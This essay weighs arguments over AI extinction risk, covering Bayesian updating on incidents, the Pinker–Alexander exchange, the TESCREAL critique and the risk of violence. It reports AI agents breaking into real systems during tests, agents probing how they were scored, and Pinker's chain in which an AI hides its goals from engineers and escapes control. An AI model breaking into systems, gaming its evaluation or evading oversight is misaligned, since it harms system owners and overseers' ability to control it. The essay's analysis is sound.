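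Englander's argument works best for cheap measures, which Narayanan and Kapoor would often support anyway. For expensive ones, the disputed number still matters. The share f is also a guess, and another reader of their essay explained why it is especially hard to estimate for AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so there is no clear "do nothing" baseline. Hubinger didn't say how much future safety work he assumed in his 10% estimate.

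### Updating on the Hugging Face break-in

Coxon told the magazine *Wired* that incidents such as the July break-in had helped spur him to speak out, though he thought the problem was broader. A Bayesian should be able to say how much the break-in changes her estimate of the chance of extinction by AI. If she put that chance at 2% beforehand, her odds were 1 to 49. To get a likelihood ratio, she has to compare how likely the break-in would be in a world where AI will eventually kill everyone with how likely it would be in a world where it won't.

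Suppose she gives the break-in a 60% chance in the first world and 20% in the second. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 49 and her estimate rises to 5.8%. A colleague with the same 2% prior agrees about the first world, but he thinks clever software escapes badly built tests quite often in safe worlds too, so he gives the break-in a 50% chance in the second. His ratio is 1.2, and his estimate rises only to 2.4%.

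The people interviewed in Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, differ in a similar way. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits says that incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", which his profession knows how to reduce. But he won't predict the future, and he says alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne is more struck by what is new, because AI attackers, unlike human ones, don't have to sleep and can arrive as ten thousand coordinated agents.

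In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and described them as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. A mistake in setting up a test could happen whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so the July description suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1. Recklessness in the models would raise the ratio, because Carlsmith's third premise is about whether training can remove such tendencies. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents mainly acted to learn how they were being scored, rather than to gain power for its own sake, would lower it slightly.

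The ratio matters even more when there are several incidents. The table starts from 2% each time, and its last column treats the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents as five independent pieces of evidence.

| Likelihood ratio | After one incident | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.2 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 83% |

The 83% is not credible because it treats the five incidents as independent evidence. They involved similar models in similar tests, so once one had happened the others were much less surprising, and all five together count for little more than the first. A person who feels a little more afraid each time she reads about a new incident is doing roughly the same calculation, and Cantrill's warning about contagion applies to her.

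A ratio below 1 could also be reasonable. If the worlds that survive tend to be those where an early scare prompts people to respond, a harmless break-in could be mildly good news. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had lowered their estimates for a similar reason.

Nobody can measure these ratios. Doctors know how often a test gives a false positive because they have tested many healthy people, but AI has only one history, and nobody knows yet which kind of world it belongs to. So two people can accept every fact about the break-in, apply Bayes' theorem correctly, and still disagree about whether it should have frightened them.

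Before the next incident, they could each write down how likely such an incident would be if AI is heading for catastrophe and how likely if it isn't. This would make it harder to choose a ratio afterwards to suit what they already believed. Hardly anyone did this before the break-in. A worried person who now says such an event was to be expected if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a relaxed one who says it was to be expected either way, are both relying on probabilities they came up with afterwards.

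## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on whether AI fear is irrational

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's post, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate for money. Pinker had been calling stories of extinction by AI preposterous, and Alexander wanted him to defend that view to someone who would challenge it. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He said formal debates were a spectator sport that rewarded zingers, and that bets should be about checkable predictions instead of audience votes. He called Alexander brilliant but still considered the extinction stories preposterous.

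Alexander (2026) answered at great length in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He said he had never thought a debate would find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because California law doesn't allow duels. On X, he had accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid, or because they live unconventionally. Pinker denied attacking anybody and said that criticising an idea is different from criticising a person. Pinker (2026) published his full reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November.

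### What Pinker had already argued

Pinker first made the case at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about how reason and science have improved life. He thought the usual stories of AI catastrophe were self-refuting. They require people clever enough to build a superhuman mind but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can outwit everyone but misunderstands a simple request, and turns human bodies into paperclips because somebody asked for paperclips.

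The complaint that an intelligent machine wouldn't misunderstand a request fails if the machine understands the request but has learned to pursue something else. A tax adviser who exploits a loophole, for example, knows what the legislators intended. The complaint that people wouldn't deploy an untested system is better, since companies do test their systems. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so testing can reveal a danger without containing it.

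Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who worry about AI and extinction begin with a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He said that parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities reason the same way and include many of the same people. In his view, those communities went astray when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with computers that run trillions of uploaded minds. His description is fair for some arguments about the far future, but it doesn't fit Gowers's calculation, which counts only people alive now.

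### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In his September letter, Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks of any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

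Alexander replied that he needs only an everyday comparison of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. He also defended the idea of a general mental ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The language models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in poetry or forecasting.

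Abilities do rise together across AI models, but an obvious cause is that companies give each generation more computing power and more data of every kind. Those abilities needn't keep rising or add up to power over people. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on a single scale either. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and accepts that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. In his report, Carlsmith asks only whether AI will beat the best humans at certain tasks that matter, such as science and persuasion. Pinker's objection therefore undermines careless descriptions of superintelligence, but not the main arguments for concern.

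Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record of doubting AI progress, which he dates to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. In 2022 the two men joined a debate with Scott Aaronson and Gary Marcus about why GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered it correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time of Alexander's letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

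Pinker's 2023 remark is milder than Alexander makes it sound, because Pinker could doubt exponential improvement and still expect improvement. He has also predicted "better and better gadgets". But the time horizon that METR measures did grow exponentially, so he was wrong on the best-known measure. An opponent picked these examples, as Garfinkel picked Yudkowsky's worst forecasts, and they justify the same conclusion about Pinker, that nobody should rely on his authority for a forecast that AI is about to stall.

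Alexander's examples have no bearing on the other half of Pinker's argument, that knowledge takes observation and experiment. A mathematician can prove a theorem without a laboratory, so we can infer little from the Navier–Stokes proof about how fast AI could develop a weapon or learn to run a factory. The need for experiments could slow a dangerous AI a lot and would give people more chances to notice what it was doing. But it doesn't set an upper limit on what the AI could eventually learn, since human scientists need experiments too.

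### Whether a clever machine would want to dominate

Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Pinker's standard objection that the idea of AI seizing power projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Some primates evolved a taste for dominance, but nobody has to build one into a machine.

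Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that goals are separate from intelligence, and this is one of the reasons they worry. If the two are separate, intelligence won't make a machine kind any more than it will make it seek power, so the outcome depends on which goals training produces.

A system also doesn't have to enjoy power to seek it. A chess program captures queens because that helps it win. Carlsmith made the same point about resources, which help with almost any goal, and rationalists call this instrumental convergence. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, commenters who admire Pinker's books were dismayed that he had argued about AI for years without addressing this argument. The July break-in offers some support for their side, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers although they apparently had no wish to rule anyone.

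The best second-hand account of how the argument continued is a humorous piece by Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, which awards points to both men in Rand's voice. In this telling, Alexander argues that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended. Pinker answers that we are protected because AI relies on chips and electricity that people provide, but Alexander expects people to hand over that control.

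Pinker is right that an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. But a patient AI would wait, and the passage from "AI 2027" that opens his November essay describes one that covers the prairies with factories and solar panels before it attacks people. His point about electricity is a good reason to doubt a sudden massacre in the next year or two, but it becomes weaker as companies automate more power stations and factories.

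### Six links and a 30% chance

Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that this is higher than bettors' odds that Marco Rubio will be the next Republican presidential nominee. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", meaning that they have no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this charge more carefully.

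Pinker then did some arithmetic of his own. According to a Chinese translation of the essay, he listed six things that all have to happen before AI can exterminate humanity. For the total to reach 30%, each must have a probability of about 82%:

0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30

| Pinker's link | Complication |
|---|---|
| A superhuman AI can invent something like airborne bacteria-sized machines that kill on a timer | A less exotic weapon might do |
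| It adopts the goal, or the subgoal, of killing everyone | People could die as a side effect of something else it does |
| It hides this from its engineers and escapes their control | An AI that passes the first link is probably good at this too |
| It gets the physical means to kill eight billion scattered people | The first link already includes inventing the weapon |
| It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to live | A surprise attack would leave little time to resist |
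| It carries out the whole plan perfectly in an unpredictable world | An AI that has overcome all resistance has nearly finished |

Pinker's own essay mentions the side effect. Before the list, he retells the story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", in which an AI first releases a biological weapon that gives its victims cancer. The AI may then kill people directly or keep expanding its factories until people die of side effects, such as waste heat that boils the oceans.

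The 82% also depends on how many links someone divides the story into. With three links, each would need a probability of only 67%, and with twelve, about 90%. Pinker's list counts overlapping steps separately, which makes the required figure look more extravagant than it is. Soares found the same multiple-stage problem in Carlsmith's report. If the probabilities people attach to AI only express moods, it is also hard to see how Pinker can tell that 82% is too high.

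Pinker still has a strong case against the steps in the argument that require an AI to kill everyone. People live on remote islands, in submarines and in bunkers, and an attack that kills 97% of humanity is not extinction. One of the stories he cites, by Joshua Clymer, ends with 3% of humanity alive. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises were also most doubtful about the late stages. But an AI could take permanent control without killing everyone, and many people who worry about existential risk would count that as a catastrophe too.

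Pinker makes one mistake about dates. Just after giving Alexander's odds of extinction, he says that Alexander has named no year but that "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely one, "about six weeks from now". In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and the passage Pinker quotes at the top of his essay puts the killings in mid-2030.

### Whether warnings make people give up

Pinker has argued since 2018 that constant talk of doom makes people stop trying, in which case even an accurate warning could do harm. In *Enlightenment Now*, he asked why anyone would give up cheap fuel or lobby against nuclear weapons if humanity is finished. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* reproduces his main evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century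 agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

The survey's full results are much less discouraging. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who published them in the journal *Futures* in 2015, found that about half of all respondents agreed with that statement, so a majority among the pessimists isn't much of a contrast. Almost 80% of all respondents also agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future. Many must have agreed with both, which suggests that people can look after their families and still want to change the world. The survey also can't show that warnings cause resignation, because people who already felt hopeless may have been more inclined to believe them.

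In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker defended this chapter against the critic Émile Torres. Torres had objected to how he used other writers' words, including a remark in a newspaper that any reasonable person would conclude "that humanity is screwed". Pinker replied that he had quoted it only to introduce the subject of fatalism and had never claimed that the journalist was a fatalist. This explains the quotation but adds no evidence that alarm makes people passive.

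Some writing about AI does invite resignation, most obviously Yudkowsky's 2022 essay about dying with dignity, but Alexander's does not. Robbins reports that Alexander sees two ways out, either adequate alignment research or a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours, and both would take a great deal of work. The alarm of 2026 has also spurred people to act. Tsimerman gave up a career at the top of mathematics to work on the problem, and Hinton and 400 other scientists called for a global body. These are prominent people with unusual influence, and a frightened reader with no way to help may react differently. An experiment could settle this by giving some people a 10% warning and others none, then comparing months later which group had done more, but nobody has run it.

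### Whether companies invented the fear

Many critics say the alarm about AI is motivated by money. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this accusation. The first is that AI companies advertise danger because customers will assume that a product that could kill everyone can also do their paperwork. The second is that companies talk about extinction to draw press attention away from plagiarism and water use. The third, and most popular, is that they hope frightened governments will restrict AI to a few large firms.

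The dates are strong evidence against the claim that companies *invented* the fear. Good was worried by 1970, Yudkowsky around 2002 and Amodei by 2013, years before he had an AI company. Alexander adds evidence from inside OpenAI. In 2017, Amodei hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who gave executives a presentation on avoiding a catastrophic arms race. Hedley suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley remembers OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly asking how this would help the company raise money, which suggests that Brockman didn't see the danger as a sales pitch.

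Some people have also risked or given up large sums to speak out, so they were probably not trying to raise the share price of the company they had just left. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, and he now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level.

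All this is good evidence of sincerity, but a company can profit from a sincere belief. Anthropic's chief executive now wants companies to coordinate to slow AI down. If every company slowed by the same amount, whoever was ahead would stay ahead, and a licensing system that a large firm could easily afford could put a small one out of business. Alexander's evidence about 2013 can't rule out a profit motive in 2026. The useful test is whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than they cost its rivals.

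People on the other side have interests as well. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop" because they want the technology left unregulated. Johnston grants that well-funded groups also campaign to publicise AI risk. Neither side's funding shows how dangerous AI is, since people can have a motive to exaggerate a danger that is real.

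### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's team on AI ethics, and Torres look for the motive in ideology. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists were earlier groups that wanted to remake humanity and spread into space, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics because, they argue, their members want to improve or replace the human species. They regard those who promise paradise and those who fear extinction as two branches of one movement, which they say directs money and talent towards AGI and away from people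 whom AI is already hurting.

Much of the history is right. The Singularity Institute came out of the transhumanist mailing lists, and its founders set out to build superhuman AI. The link with eugenics also has some support. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks, the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children, although he thought the process was too slow to matter.

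If growing up in these movements makes people believe in AI risk whether or not the risk is real, their belief isn't evidence for the risk, just as agreement within a selected group isn't. But it isn't evidence against the risk either, and it doesn't affect the believers' arguments or how AI systems behave in tests. Turing and Good had the idea before most of these movements existed, and Hinton and Bengio came to it from careers in computer science. The critique is stronger as a warning about values. If a small group with unusual ideas about the future of the species has money and influence, other people are entitled to ask what that group would consider a good outcome.

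Torres had earlier criticised Pinker for taking existential threats too lightly. The practical advice in *The TESCREAL Bundle* is also close to Yudkowsky's. Gebru and Torres say nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build systems for specific tasks and test them properly. Following that advice would mean giving up on AGI, which would greatly reduce the danger Yudkowsky fears.

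### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Gebru and Torres, like Shendruk, suspect that fear of extinction takes attention away from people AI is hurting now. Marcus (2026) agrees in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Even so, Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and politics.

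Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

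This is the best evidence available, and it goes against the claim that more worry of one kind means less of the other. But the experiments measured how ordinary people feel after reading headlines. Legislatures, newspapers and foundations have limited time, space and money, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if every voter cared about both. Testing this would require counting bills, articles and grants before and after a scare such as the one in September 2026.

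Merchant (2026), a critic of the technology companies, also suggests that the effect might be the opposite. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, he rejects the prediction of extinction outright, but says that people who rarely talked about AI kept asking him that week whether it was going to kill them. He thinks the companies' current conduct is bad enough that this fear may help the movement against them.

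### Harm to believers, and violence

Some people have rearranged their lives because of this fear. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that Soares doesn't put money into a retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to last. That is at least consistent with his estimate of above 77%, but it would be out of all proportion for someone who puts the chance at 10%. Forbes described a student who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AGI would kill her before she graduated. She went to work in AI safety, so whether the fear harmed her depends on what she would have done otherwise.

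Wired's account of the Zizians (2025) describes a small group, led by a blogger who had come to California to work on AI risk, that fell out with the main rationalist organisations. Six people died between 2022 and 2025 in incidents connected with the group, among them a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania and a US Border Patrol agent. The attacks weren't attempts to stop AI. The conflict with the landlord began over rent, and the agent died during a traffic stop. Fear of AI had brought several members together, but the group also had extreme views of its own about animals, ethics and the mind, so it is hard to say how much the fear contributed.

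An attack in April 2026 had a closer connection to fear of AI. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man and said he had been carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI.

We can't estimate how often these warnings lead to violence from a handful of cases among the many people who have heard them, and violent people attach themselves to many causes, including good ones. But a person who is certain that a company will kill eight billion people can persuade himself that almost anything is justified to stop it. If he gives that outcome a 10% chance, and his own attack almost no chance of preventing it, he has nothing to weigh against the harm he is sure to do. Expressing certainty in public is therefore more dangerous than expressing concern, as well as less accurate.

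The translated essay also mentions Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be prepared to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky was writing about states enforcing an agreement, and every arms treaty relies on some threat. Even so, the threat makes sense only if the AI in that data centre is more likely to destroy humanity than the war is. It is easy to justify if the estimated risk from AI is above 95%, but would be reckless if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38% for the whole century.

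### A position between the two

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. The safeguards Pinker proposes include making companies liable for the harm they cause, and Alexander wants limits on computing power.

On 10 November, between Alexander's letter and Pinker's rejoinder, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, which is where Pinker's forecasts went wrong. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations,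 which change slowly, to determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended ones.

Their main recommendation is institutional reform, and they regard society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents as the most neglected defence against AI. This would make sense to both men. Better protection for power stations and hospitals helps against human criminals and clumsy software, the dangers Pinker takes most seriously. It would also make the fourth and fifth links in his chain less likely. Halving the probability of any one link halves the total, so even an estimate of 30% would fall to 15%. Alexander would probably object that no ordinary defence would hold against a superintelligence, in which case the probability of the fifth link would hardly change.

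That objection matters only if AI becomes as good at open-ended problems as it already is at mathematics. An AI that proves theorems but handles open-ended problems badly would struggle to run a secret campaign against governments and armies, where surprises are constant and nobody tells it whether its answers are right. If the gap closes, the middle position loses much of its support, and researchers can measure that progress year by year.
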